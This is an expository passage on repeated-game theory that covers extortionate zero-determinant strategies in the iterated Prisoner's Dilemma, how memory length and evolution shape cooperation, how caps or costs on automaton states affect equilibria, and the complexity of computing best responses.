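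### Extortion with one round of memory

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a stronger form of control. Their strategies depend only on the previous round but, unlike the machines discussed so far, randomise their moves. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, p₁ to p₄, for use after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action written first.

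Press and Dyson derived their result from the determinant of a matrix, hence the name "zero-determinant strategies". A shorter argument leads to the same place. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD in the long run. The player cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Since each round follows another, that share must also equal v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

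v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0.

This holds whatever the opponent does. Now let X be the player's payoff in a round and Y the opponent's, and suppose the player picks the probabilities so that the four coefficients p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃ and p₄ equal αX + βY + γ in the corresponding outcomes. The equation then says that the long-run averages x and y satisfy

αx + βy + γ = 0.

The player has imposed a linear relation on the two payoffs single-handedly.

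For extortion, Press and Dyson set the coefficients to φ[(X − P) − χ(Y − P)], where P is the payoff for mutual defection, here 1. The extortion factor χ is the ratio that the player wants between the two surpluses over P, and φ is a scale that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. With χ = 3 and φ = 0.1, the largest scale possible for that factor, the calculation goes as follows:

| Previous round | X − 1 | Y − 1 | (X − 1) − 3(Y − 1) | Times 0.1 | Probability of cooperating |
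|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| CD | −1 | 3 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| DC | 3 | −1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is a variant of tit-for-tat that always answers defection with defection but answers cooperation with cooperation only 60% of the time. Against an opponent who always cooperates, 60% of rounds end in mutual cooperation and 40% end with only the extortioner defecting. The extortioner averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 and the opponent 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so their surpluses over 1 are 2.4 and 0.8. If the opponent cooperates at random in half the rounds, the averages are 2.2 and 1.4. If it always defects, both get 1. The extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's in every case, and the opponent does best by always cooperating.

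Raising the factor brings the extortioner's best payoff closer to 11/3 and the opponent's closer to 1. The best machine to commit to has the same limits, so extortion doesn't earn more than a well-chosen machine could. But extortion also prevents the opponent from changing the ratio, however the opponent plays.

The same algebra lets a player fix the opponent's average payoff in this game at any value from 1 to 3. For example, a player who cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 holds every opponent to an average of exactly 2. Players can't fix their own payoffs this way.

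Press and Dyson expected extortion to work best on what they called an evolutionary player, who adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff and ignores the extortioner's reasons. In simulations with an extortion factor of 5 and the more usual payoff of 5 for a lone defector, such players changed their strategies in small steps until they reached their highest possible payoff. The extortioner then got 3.94 and they got 1.59.

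### Whether the shorter memory sets the terms

Press and Dyson also claimed that whichever player remembers less "in effect sets the rules of the game". They proved that, for any pair of strategies in which one player has a shorter memory than the opponent, the opponent has another strategy that uses only the shorter memory and gives both players the same average payoffs as the original pair.

To construct it, we average the opponent's behaviour over everything that it remembers and the other player doesn't. Write H for the history that both remember and K for the older history that only the opponent remembers. After H, the substitute strategy takes each action with probability

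P(action | H) = the sum over K of P(action | H, K) × P(K | H).

The short-memory player can't react to K, so to that player the opponent's use of K is just another source of random moves.

The probabilities P(K | H), however, depend on how both players play. If the short-memory opponent uses a different strategy, the histories differ and the long-memory player needs a different substitute. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a single short-memory substitute that does as well as the long-memory strategy against every opponent. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) defends Press and Dyson's conclusion that a player with longer memory can't outplay these strategies, but concedes that this player won't know before the game begins what to average over.

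The gap matters whenever a player doesn't know which opponent it faces. Suppose the opponent is either the extortioner with factor 3 or a player who cooperates in 60% of rounds regardless of what the other player does. The best plan is to cooperate forever against the extortioner, which earns 1.8 per round, and to defect forever against the random player, which earns 2.8. The player can't tell the two opponents apart as long as it keeps cooperating.

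A player that remembers only one round can't do its best against both the extortioner and the random player. To get 1.8 from the extortioner, it must always go on cooperating once it has cooperated, and to get 2.8 from the random player, it must always go on defecting once it has defected. A player that follows both rules repeats its opening move for the whole game, whichever opponent it faces.

A player with more memory can defect for eleven rounds and watch how its opponent plays in the last ten. The extortioner defects in all ten, while the random player has only about a 0.01% chance of doing so. The player can therefore choose the right plan almost every time. It needs the memory to identify its opponent, but by the theorem it needs none to carry out the plan.

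One extra state was decisive when tiny machines played matching pennies, also because the player doesn't know whether its opponent always plays heads or always plays tails.

Other results limit this claim. Wang and Lin (2019) prove in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* that a strategy that remembers k rounds and never rules out any action always has a best reply that also remembers k rounds and uses no randomness. In a tournament against several opponents, the best single strategy may have to randomise. Chen, Lin and colleagues found in *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games* that, in games of fixed length, the best reply to a k-round strategy may need more than any constant amount of memory.

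A long-memory player can also use a one-round extortion strategy by ignoring everything before the last round. Its longer memory is therefore a disadvantage only if the opponent expects it to use that memory to find a better reply.

*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) shows that even strategies that react only to the opponent's last move are enough to enforce additive constraints on payoffs. The extortioner in the table is one such strategy, since it is equally likely to cooperate after CC and after DC. The paper also works out how patient players in discounted games must be for a given kind of control to be possible.

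### Opponents who refuse

The extortioner controls the ratio of the surpluses but not their size. An opponent who would rather have nothing than a quarter of the total surplus can defect forever. The opponent then gives up 0.8 per round, and the extortioner loses 2.4. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. An opponent with a "theory of mind", who thinks the extortioner can change strategy, may refuse in the hope of a lower factor.

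If the extortioner has fixed the strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, the opponent achieves nothing by refusing. This is the same argument as Gilboa and Samet's. An extortioner who follows the game closely and could lower the extortion factor is in a weaker position than one who can't, because the opponent has a reason to hold out only against the first.

Some programs can resist extortion. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes players who predict the opponent's moves, judge whether the terms are acceptable and defect if they are not. If an extortioner can change its strategy, these players can push it towards a fairer one. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) tested for extortion in the largest known collection of programs for the game. Some fairly simple programs with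 longer memories could avoid a lasting feud with an extortioner. Press and Dyson had expected this of a player with a theory of mind, which a program that remembers only one round cannot have. But *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) found that people facing an extortionate program mostly gave in over time.

Being unable to adapt is an advantage only when the other player can adapt. Two extortioners do badly against each other. Neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, so once both defect in the same round, each gets a payoff of 1 in every later round.

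### Extortion in populations

This weakness becomes serious in a population where players meet at random and copy whoever earns more, because a strategy that becomes common mostly meets itself. Suppose some players always cooperate and the rest extort with a factor of 3. Extortioners earn 3.4 from cooperators but only 1 from each other, while cooperators earn 3 from each other and 1.8 from extortioners. The two do equally well when extortioners make up a third of the population, and everyone then averages 2.6, less than the 3 they would earn without extortioners.

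Extortion does worse against tit-for-tat. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player soon fall into mutual defection and get 1 each, while tit-for-tat players get 3 from each other. Extortioners die out even though they never do worse than their opponents.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, study a similar case with a strategy that fixes the opponent's payoff, here at 2. In their version of the game, a lone defector gets 5. The rival strategy is "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. The controlling strategy beats win-stay, lose-shift by about 2.45 to 2, but it earns only 2 against itself, while win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 against itself. In their calculations, the controlling strategy died out even when it started with 90% of the population.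 When they let strategies mutate, a population of 1,024 controlling players evolved away from that strategy within about 500 generations.

Hilbe and co-authors reached a similar conclusion in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). Among strategies that remember only the previous round, zero-determinant strategies become established only in very small populations. In a population of two, a single extortioner never plays another extortioner and only has to outscore its one opponent.

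But the same algebra produces strategies that thrive in large populations. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) measures payoffs as shortfalls from mutual cooperation instead of surpluses over mutual defection. A generous player ensures that any shortfall is larger for itself than for its opponent. In our game, one such player always repays cooperation and forgives 2 defections in 11. Against constant defection it gets 0.82 and its opponent gets 1.55, so its shortfall from 3 is one and a half times its opponent's. It never outscores an opponent, but two such players get 3 each when they play each other.

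Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if natural selection does not favour any new strategy taking over the population. Under weak selection in a population of N players, a generous strategy of this kind is robust when the opponent's shortfall is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) times its own. This threshold is about 0.51 for 100 players. The ratio of two thirds in our example meets it in any population of five or more. In simulations that allowed every strategy with one round of memory, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

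Robustness holds against newcomers with any length of memory. Stewart and Plotkin had to prove this separately because Press and Dyson's theorem covers only matches against a short-memory player. Newcomers in a population also play each other, and longer memory can change their payoffs in those matches.

### Opponents who recognise each other

Adami and Hintze make this point under the heading "Short-memory players cannot set the rules of the game". A player with a longer memory can recognise its own kind from their moves, cooperate with them and try to control everyone else. They calculate that a controlling strategy whose players wear a visible tag beats constant defection if it starts with more than 20% of the population. If the defectors can also recognise and cooperate with their own kind, the threshold rises to 69%. Players who imitate the signal can wipe out the advantage, so Adami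 and Hintze expect an arms race.

Such signals can evolve without a designer. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) pitted 164 strategies against each other in simulated populations and used evolutionary algorithms to train new ones. Some of the trained strategies developed a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that let them recognise copies of themselves. The handshakes made them the best at resisting invaders. In these populations, strategies with long memories outperformed many that do well in two-player matches.

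Recent work suggests that longer memory is useful in populations, though for promoting cooperation rather than for extortion. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) analyses strategies of any memory length on any network of players, and finds that long-memory strategies promote cooperation more effectively than short ones. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports that, with longer memory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium even when cooperating costs almost as much as it gives the other player, but that evolution might not find the strategies that sustain it. With three rounds of memory, there are 64 possible histories and 2⁶⁴ strategies without randomness, too many to search systematically.

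## The view that limits make cooperation possible

In an endless Prisoner's Dilemma, players with unlimited computing power can cooperate because each can punish the other's defection. If both know that the game ends after T rounds, nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so cooperation fails there and, as a result, in all the earlier rounds too. Limiting the size of the players' machines can restore cooperation, because a machine too small to count to T can't single out the last round.

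### Why a known last round destroys cooperation

With our payoffs, a player gets 3 points whenever the opponent cooperates, plus 1 point whenever the player defects. Defecting in any round therefore gains 1 point immediately. The only reason to cooperate is that the opponent may respond to a defection by defecting later, which loses the player 3 points each time.

Suppose two unlimited players were in an equilibrium with some cooperation, and let t be the last round in which either might cooperate. Both will defect in every later round regardless, so a player who defects in round t instead of cooperating gains 1 point and loses nothing later. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, so unlimited players defect in every round. Neyman notes that this remains true if the players can exchange messages or coordinate their plans, although people in experiments often cooperate. In a game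 of 100 rounds, each player gets 100 points instead of the 300 that full cooperation would bring.

Now suppose that both players use tit-for-tat for 100 rounds and score 300 points each. A player who defects before the last round gains 1 point but loses 3 in the next round. The other player can't retaliate against a defection in round 100, so the only way to score more than 300 is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, for a total of 301.

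This plan needs 100 states. Until the last round, the player's machine always receives the same input, cooperation. If it were in the same state in rounds 40 and 60, it would also be in the same state 20 rounds later, in rounds 60 and 80, and then in rounds 80 and 100. But it has to cooperate in round 80 and defect in round 100. The same argument works for any two rounds, so each round needs its own state.

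If both players' machines are limited to some number of states between 2 and 99, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself in a 100-round game. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* use this example for a game of n rounds, with machines of at least 2 and fewer than n states.

Cooperation is possible even when only one player is limited. Suppose the first player may use at most 98 states and the second has no limit. The first plays tit-for-tat, while the second plays tit-for-tat for 99 rounds and defects in round 100. The first player gets 297 points and the second gets 301. The first player could get more only by cooperating through round 98 or 99 and then defecting, which takes 99 or 100 states. The second player's strategy is a best reply to tit-for-tat, so neither player can gain by changing strategy, and they cooperate for 99 rounds.

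A mild limit can have such a large effect because players gain so little by defecting, only 1 point in about 300. Rubinstein mentions 1978 work by Roy Radner that uses this fact without counting states. In it, players settle for strategies that are almost best replies. Players who ignore gains of 0.01 per round would stay with tit-for-tat in our game.

### Using up the states that counting would need

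In a game of T rounds, tit-for-tat no longer sustains cooperation once both players have at least T states, because each can count to the last round. But in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that players with much larger machines can still cooperate. They start with a sequence of actions, which Rubinstein calls "a password to heaven", that uses so many states that a player who can perform it has too few left to keep track of when the game ends.

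A single fixed sequence of moves can use up at most T states, because the game has only T rounds. To use up the states of a larger machine, each player must be ready for many different openings by the opponent. In Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's 1994 version, the players first exchange what the University of Illinois slides call "business cards". They then cooperate, but each must occasionally prove that it still remembers the opponent's card.

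A simplified calculation shows how this fills the memory. Suppose a game has 10,000 rounds and each player is limited to a million states. Each card is a random string of 10 actions, so there are 1,024 possible cards. After the players exchange cards, play runs in cycles of 975 rounds, almost all of them mutual cooperation, with a short memory test in each cycle. A player has to remember the opponent's card between tests, so it needs a separate set of 975 states for each possible card. With the states for reading the card, the total is about 999,400 states, just under the limit.

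To defect in the last round against one of these cards, a player would need a separate state for nearly every round of the game, about 9,000 more than before. It has fewer than 600 states to spare, so it would have to give up nine other cards. If the opponent has the chosen card, the player gains 1 point. If the opponent has one of the nine abandoned cards, the player fails the first test, the opponent defects for the remaining 9,000 rounds or so, and the player loses about 18,000 points. All cards are equally likely, so the player should expect to lose far more than it gains. A full proof also has to ensure that every card is equally profitable to its owner, because otherwise the players would not be willing to draw their cards at random.

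Neyman proved in 1985 that for any whole number k, if T is large enough and both players' limits lie between T to the power 1/k and T to the power k, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of 3. With k = 10, both players can average at least 2.9 in equilibrium even if their machines can have T¹⁰ states.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis extended the result to larger machines and to other games with rational payoffs. According to Neyman's survey, they showed that players can sustain any single outcome that gives each of them more than their opponent can hold them to. Neyman's 1998 paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, extends this to mixtures of outcomes. In a long but finite Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium payoffs then approximate all those the folk theorem allows in an endless one. The smaller of the two limits on machine size must grow with the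 length of the game, but more slowly than exponentially. The other player's machine may have any number of states, as in our example with 98.

The effect disappears when both limits grow exponentially and fast enough. In a game of T rounds, a player may have to act after any of 2ᵀ − 1 histories. A machine with one state for each of these histories can carry out any strategy, so a limit of that size excludes no strategy, and the players defect in every round, as they would without limits. For 100 rounds, that is about 10³⁰ states.

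Limits of this kind make cooperation possible but not inevitable. Constant defection needs only one state and is still an equilibrium under any limit. Very unequal arrangements, in which one player's average payoff is barely above 1, are also equilibria.

The result also depends on how hard it is to keep track of the date. Suppose that players have a clock that doesn't count towards their limit, like the stronger player in Neyman's zero-sum theorem, so that the limit applies only to the number of possible continuations in a given round. A player who switches to defecting from round t onwards then never needs more continuations than before, so the argument for unlimited players applies again, and cooperation in a game of known length unravels from the last round. Neyman's theorem therefore doesn't explain why two firms with little memory would cooperate until their contract ends if they can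 easily keep track of the date. The random-cycle defence still works when players have such a clock.

### When every state has a price

Rubinstein's 1986 model limits players in another way, by assuming that they prefer the smaller of two machines that earn the same. The game repeats forever, and the preference represents a tiny deduction from a player's payoff in every round for each state of its machine, whether or not that state is used.

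The grim strategy fails this test. If both players use it, each averages 3, and neither can do better. But neither ever enters the punishment state, so either player can drop it and still average 3 with one state instead of two. The remaining machine always cooperates, so the opponent can now average 4 by always defecting. Tit-for-tat also fails, because two tit-for-tat players never use the state in which they defect. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly.

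A threat can therefore survive only if carrying it out is part of normal play. Rubinstein's later survey gives a two-state machine that meets this condition:

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showoff (start) | defects | Showoff | Cooperative |
| Cooperative | cooperates | Cooperative | Showoff |

If both players use this machine, they both defect in the first round and then cooperate forever. Each averages 3, since a single round doesn't affect the long-run average. A player who defects against the Cooperative state gets 4 but then faces the Showoff state, where it can get at most 1, so alternating between these payoffs averages only 2.5.

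Neither player can gain by dropping a state either. A player who always defects averages 2.5, and one who always cooperates gets 0 because the opponent stays in Showoff until it sees a defection. The display of force at the start therefore keeps both players from dropping the state that they need for punishment.

This machine is the win-stay, lose-shift strategy from the evolutionary studies, except that it begins by defecting. If one of two such players misreads a move, they return to cooperating after two bad rounds.

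In another stable arrangement, the players take turns. Each has a state called Take, in which it defects until the opponent cooperates, and a state called Give, in which it cooperates once and then returns to Take. If one starts in Take and the other in Give, their payoffs alternate between 4 and 0, an average of 2 each. If a player refuses to cooperate when its turn comes, the opponent stays in Take and keeps defecting. This punishment requires no extra state, because the players already use Take when they alternate.

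### Whether players can drop states later

In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein did not accept the machine with the Showoff state as a solution. Players in that model can replace their machines at any time during the game. After the first round, neither needs the Showoff state, so both drop it, which removes the threat. Rubinstein concluded that cooperation can't be the outcome. Only constant defection and cycles of taking turns remain, with payoffs between (1,3) and (3,1).

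Rubinstein shows that players can't sustain cooperation in most rounds by mixing in some rounds of mutual defection to keep the punishment states in use. If a player defects when it should cooperate, the opponent's machine can only respond by jumping to another point in the cycle. This hurts the defector only if the jump skips a stretch with a higher average payoff than the cycle as a whole. Protecting every round of cooperation would require such stretches to follow one another until they made up one or more whole cycles. That is impossible, because the average payoff over any number of whole cycles is the same as over one.

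Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, analysed the version in which players choose their machines once, before the game starts, and cooperation is possible again. A government that writes a rule into its constitution is close to this model, while a firm that can quietly dismiss its lawyers once the other side has seen them is closer to the 1986 one.

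### Why the two machines mirror each other

Even when players can't revise their machines, their desire to save states means that both machines in an equilibrium must have the same number of states. A best reply never needs more states than the machine it responds to, so a player with the larger machine could replace it with a smaller one that earns at least as much.

Each machine must also avoid repeating a state until the full cycle is complete. Suppose one player's machine returned to an earlier state too soon. The opponent could then make it repeat the rounds in between forever, or skip them. The opponent would repeat those rounds if they gave it a higher payoff than the cycle's average, and skip them if they gave a lower one. Their payoff must therefore equal the average, but then the opponent can skip them without loss and use a machine with fewer states.

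Finally, the players must always change their actions at the same time. This rules out the cycle in which both cooperate in one round and only the first player defects in the next, with average payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5. The second player cooperates in both rounds, so it can use the same state for both. If its machine has to do something different afterwards, the first player's switch from C to D can trigger the change, which Rubinstein calls a "free" service. But once the second player merges the two states, it can no longer punish the first for defecting in every round.

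The cycle can therefore combine either mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or rounds in which only one player defects with rounds in which only the other does, but nothing else. The first mixture gives payoffs on the line from (1,1) to (3,3). The second gives payoffs on the line from (1,3) to (3,1), because each player must get at least 1. The two lines cross at (2,2).

Without a fee, equilibrium payoffs fill the whole four-sided area with corners at (1,1), (11/3,1), (3,3) and (1,11/3). A negligible fee shrinks this area to two lines that form a cross, a change Abreu and Rubinstein call a "striking discontinuity". Full cooperation is still possible in equilibrium, but most unequal divisions are not. According to Rubinstein's survey, he and Abreu also obtained similar results for discounted payoffs and for players willing to give up some payoff for a simpler machine.

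The shrinking depends on players who drop a state without considering how the opponent will respond. In *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, Hubie Chen (2010) proposes players who simplify a strategy only if the opponent would still have no reason to deviate afterwards. Two players with the grim strategy then keep their punishment states, because the only simpler best reply is to always cooperate, which would tempt the opponent to defect. Chen calls such a pair of strategies a "lean equilibrium" and shows that every equilibrium of Abreu and Rubinstein's kind is also lean.

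It makes sense to assume that players are careful if the opponent would find out that a player had dropped a threat. If neither player can see inside the other's machine, a player can drop an unused state and save the fee without the opponent noticing. Rubinstein's players are then more realistic, at least when only one of them is dropping states.

### Costly memory and hidden machines

Abreu and Rubinstein assume that players will add any number of states to their machines for even the smallest gain in payoff, and that each player picks one machine without randomizing. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, drop both assumptions. In their model, a player's payoff is its long-run average minus c for every state in its machine, and players may choose their machines at random. As c approaches zero, every possible pair of payoffs that gives both players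 more than 1 can be an equilibrium payoff, as in the folk theorem.

A positive c is not enough to produce this result by itself. If players can't choose at random, the equilibrium payoffs form the same cross as before when c is small enough. Random choice alone adds new equilibrium payoffs in at least one game, but Hernández and Solan don't know the full set, so whether it would be enough is an open question.

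They illustrate their construction with the payoffs 7/6 and 19/6, about 1.17 and 3.17, which are well away from the cross. The players reach them by repeating a cycle of six rounds, one of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation and three in which only the second player defects. Before that, they go through a long opening. For some large number k, play has three phases:

1. Both defect for k³ rounds, to show that they can punish.
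2. They alternate between k rounds of mutual cooperation and k rounds of mutual defection, for a total of 2k + 1 blocks. Hernández and Solan call this "babbling".
3. They repeat the six-round cycle forever.

In the 2018 version of their paper, they compare this to two strangers who first exchange threats, then make a lot of small talk, and finally get down to business.

Both players do the same thing in every round of the opening, so each needs a separate state for almost every round. They reuse states from the babbling phase for the final cycle. A player can't save states by leaving out the punishment, because a machine with fewer states wouldn't get through the opening.

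Reusing states creates weak spots. The first player's machine, for example, has three states that play one role in the opening and another in the cycle, so it must accept either action from the opponent in those states. An opponent who knew which states these were could exploit them without being punished. Each player therefore chooses at random among about k/4 versions of its machine, which have their weak spots in different places.

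An opponent who looks for versions to exploit and guesses wrong sets off another k³ rounds of punishment, and needs about k³ more states to get through it and try again. A machine that exploits L of the versions needs at least L × k³ states and gains less than 12L/k per round, so the search is not worthwhile if c is more than 12/k⁴. But c must also be low enough for the opening to be worthwhile for the players. This holds if c is less than η/(4k³), where η is slightly less than the worse-off player's surplus over 1, here 1/6.

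Both conditions can hold only if k is more than 288, so the players start with over 24 million rounds of mutual defection. With k = 1,000, each machine has about a billion states. The penalty per state must then be between about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ points per round, which adds up to between 0.01 and 0.04 points per round for the whole machine.

Hernández and Solan admit that their machines are "outrageously large". Their theorem shows that the cross is not a general consequence of penalizing memory. We can conclude little from it about players with a few dozen states, for whom the penalty per state would have to be much higher.

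Abreu and Rubinstein had doubts about random choice, because randomising is itself a complex operation that limited players would want to avoid. Hernández and Solan reply with the example of an employer who trains a salesperson, who then follows the training mechanically when dealing with buyers from many firms. The employer who designs the training may be able to randomise. Even if nobody does, the salesperson doesn't know which training the next buyer has had, and this uncertainty works like a random choice.

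### A cap and a price are different theories

Most models of limited players either cap the number of states or attach a price to each one. It is tempting to treat these as two versions of the same idea, but they lead to different predictions. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the results are as follows:

| Model | Length of the game | Limit | Average payoffs in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | T rounds | none | only (1,1) |
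| Neyman | T rounds, with T large | cap that grows more slowly than exponentially | nearly all pairs of at least 1 each |
| Standard theory | endless | none | all pairs of at least 1 each |
| Rubinstein (1986) | endless | tiny price, states can be dropped during play | (1,1) and the line between (1,3) and (3,1), without its ends |
| Abreu and Rubinstein | endless | tiny price, machines chosen once | the cross |
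| Hernández and Solan | endless | small real price, machines chosen at random | all pairs of more than 1 each |

Strictly speaking, only Neyman's cap on states makes cooperation possible, because it allows cooperation in a game that otherwise had none. A penalty for each state removes outcomes from a game in which cooperation was already possible, and Hernández and Solan restore those outcomes.

The two kinds of limit also create opposite problems. A cap lets players keep unused threats if they have room for them, but it may also leave them enough spare states to count to the end. If each state instead reduces a player's payoff, players drop spare states on their own, but they may drop their threats too. Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in our 100-round game with a cap of 99 states. It stops being an equilibrium if Rubinstein's tiny deduction per state replaces the cap, because a player would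 do better either by adding 98 states to gain 1 point or by dropping the state used for punishment.

However, players can also cooperate without a cap on states if each state they use takes enough points off their score. Suppose both use the machine with the Showoff state for 100 rounds, so that each gets 1 + 99 × 3 = 298 points before deductions. A player can get more only by defecting in the last round, which brings 299 points but takes 99 states instead of two. This isn't worthwhile if the deduction for each state is more than 1/97 of a point for the whole game. A player with a single state gets at most 250 points, so neither will give up a state unless the deduction is more than 48 points. Between these two values, the players cooperate for 99 rounds, and their threats are safe because they have shown them at the start.

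The sharpest disagreement is between models in which complexity lowers a player's payoff and models in which it only breaks ties between strategies with equal payoffs. Rubinstein chose the tie-breaking version mainly for simplicity, as an approximation to a small penalty. The approximation is good for endless games with fixed machines, but in a game of known length it removes the penalty that would keep players from counting rounds.

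The right model depends on what a player can change. Hernández and Solan suggest codebreaking as an example where a cap fits, since governments will pay almost anything for a little more computing power but can't go beyond the available technology. They also consider organisations that can grow at a cost but can't shrink. Such players would never drop an unused threat, so Rubinstein's explanation of why grim collapses would not apply to them.

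### What counting states leaves out

Counting a machine's states ignores its transitions, and therefore how closely the player has to watch the opponent. Tit-for-tat and a machine that alternates between C and D whatever happens both have two states, but only tit-for-tat has to check the opponent's action in every round. Chen reports that Banks and Sundaram studied a measure that takes this monitoring into account.

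In Abreu and Rubinstein's equilibria, a machine is in a different state at each point of its cycle, and the opponent takes only one action in each state. The machine's response to the other action is never used in normal play, just like grim's punishment state. If monitoring lowers a player's payoff at all, a player with the Showoff machine does better to defect once and then cooperate forever without watching the opponent. Showoff's opening display gives the player a reason to keep the punishment state, but not to keep checking whether punishment is needed. The opponent's best reply is then to defect forever, so the equilibrium fails. Taking turns fails for the same reason, as does everything else on the cross except constant defection.

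Chen's own measures of complexity leave out threats. One counts a machine's states except "threat states", from which the machine never returns and in which it holds the opponent to the lowest payoff it can enforce. Another counts only transitions to states that are not threat states. If threat states are not counted, a player gains nothing by dropping grim's punishment state, so two grim players can go on cooperating even if they simplify their machines as readily as Rubinstein's players do. Whether a small penalty for complexity destroys cooperation in an endless game therefore depends on whether it applies to memory, attention or keeping a threat ready.

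The choice of complexity measure should matter less under a cap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state leads to at most two others, so counting transitions instead of states changes a machine's size by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the range from T to the power 1/k to T to the power k in Neyman's theorem. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) gives one player a finite automaton and the other a perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Each kind of machine can carry out some strategies that the other can't. With suitable bounds on the complexity of both, cooperation in almost every round is still an equilibrium outcome.

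## The view that finding a good reply is harder than playing one

Neyman's players can run only small machines, and Rubinstein's lose a little payoff for every state their machine has, but both choose the best machine without doing any computing. From the late 1980s, economists and computer scientists asked how much computing this choice takes. Finding the best reply to a single known machine takes very little. But small changes to the problem make it so hard that probably no computer could solve every case in a reasonable time, and for some computer programs, a best reply exists but no program can play it.

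### One known machine

A player who knows the opponent's machine can draw it as a map. The states are places on the map, and each action of the player leads from one place to another and earns a payoff on the way. For tit-for-tat, the map has four connections:

| State of tit-for-tat | Player's action | Player's payoff | Next state of tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | cooperates | 3 | c |
| c | defects | 4 | d |
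| d | cooperates | 0 | c |
| d | defects | 1 | d |

This map has three loops that visit no state twice. Staying in c earns 3 per round, alternating between c and d earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and staying in d earns 1. The best reply is therefore to cooperate forever.

Any long route through n states breaks up into simple loops, with fewer than n rounds left over, so its long-run average can't be higher than that of the best loop it uses. The player can therefore ignore more complicated routes, but it must be able to reach the loop it chooses. Against grim, for example, the loop worth 3 is out of reach after a single defection.

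Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, point out that dynamic programming finds the best loop efficiently. One way is to calculate, for each starting state, the highest total payoff for reaching every state in one round, then in two, and so on up to n rounds, where n is the number of states. Each calculation uses the results of the one before. With two actions, this takes about 2n³ steps. For a machine with 1,000 states, an ordinary computer can do the two billion steps in seconds. Playing the reply then takes no more states than the opponent has.

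The same approach works for opponents who recall only the last k rounds, with the outcomes of those rounds as the states. In an endless game, a player needs to recall no more than k rounds to play a best reply to such an opponent. Chen, Lin and colleagues proved that for every k, recalling fewer rounds is not enough against some of these opponents.

With two actions each, k rounds have 4ᵏ possible outcomes, which is about a million for k = 10 and a trillion for k = 20. The table that lists the opponent's moves is equally long, so computing the reply is fast only relative to the size of that table. But for k = 1, Wang and Lin show that a player has to compare only 11 deterministic replies against an opponent who recalls one round and never rules out any action.

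### Several machines at once

Finding a good reply becomes hard when one sequence of moves has to suit many machines. Suppose the opponent has picked one of 400 machines at random. All of them defect for the first 100 rounds, so the player can't tell them apart. After that, the chosen machine cooperates forever if the player has passed its test, and defects forever otherwise. One machine's test might require the player to have done at least one of three things: cooperated in round 3, defected in round 17 or cooperated in round 42. Each machine needs only about 200 states, because it only has to track the round and whether the player has passed.

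From round 101 on, the player should defect, which earns 4 per round after a pass and 1 after a failure. To be certain of 4, the player must find 100 opening moves that pass all 400 tests. It can check any one opening quickly, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible openings.

This is a version of the satisfiability problem, the best-known NP-hard problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method. A method is "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

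In *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, Ben-Porath (1990) showed that when a player is uncertain about the opponent's machine, finding a best reply takes more than polynomial time, and so does deciding whether a given machine is a best reply. Both tasks take polynomial time if the number of machines the opponent might have is known in advance, even when the player is also unsure of the payoffs.

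A player can keep track of a few machines at once. Two machines with 1,000 states each have a million pairs of states, which a computer can easily handle. But ten such machines have up to 10³⁰ combinations, so a problem that is polynomial for any fixed number of machines can still be infeasible in practice.

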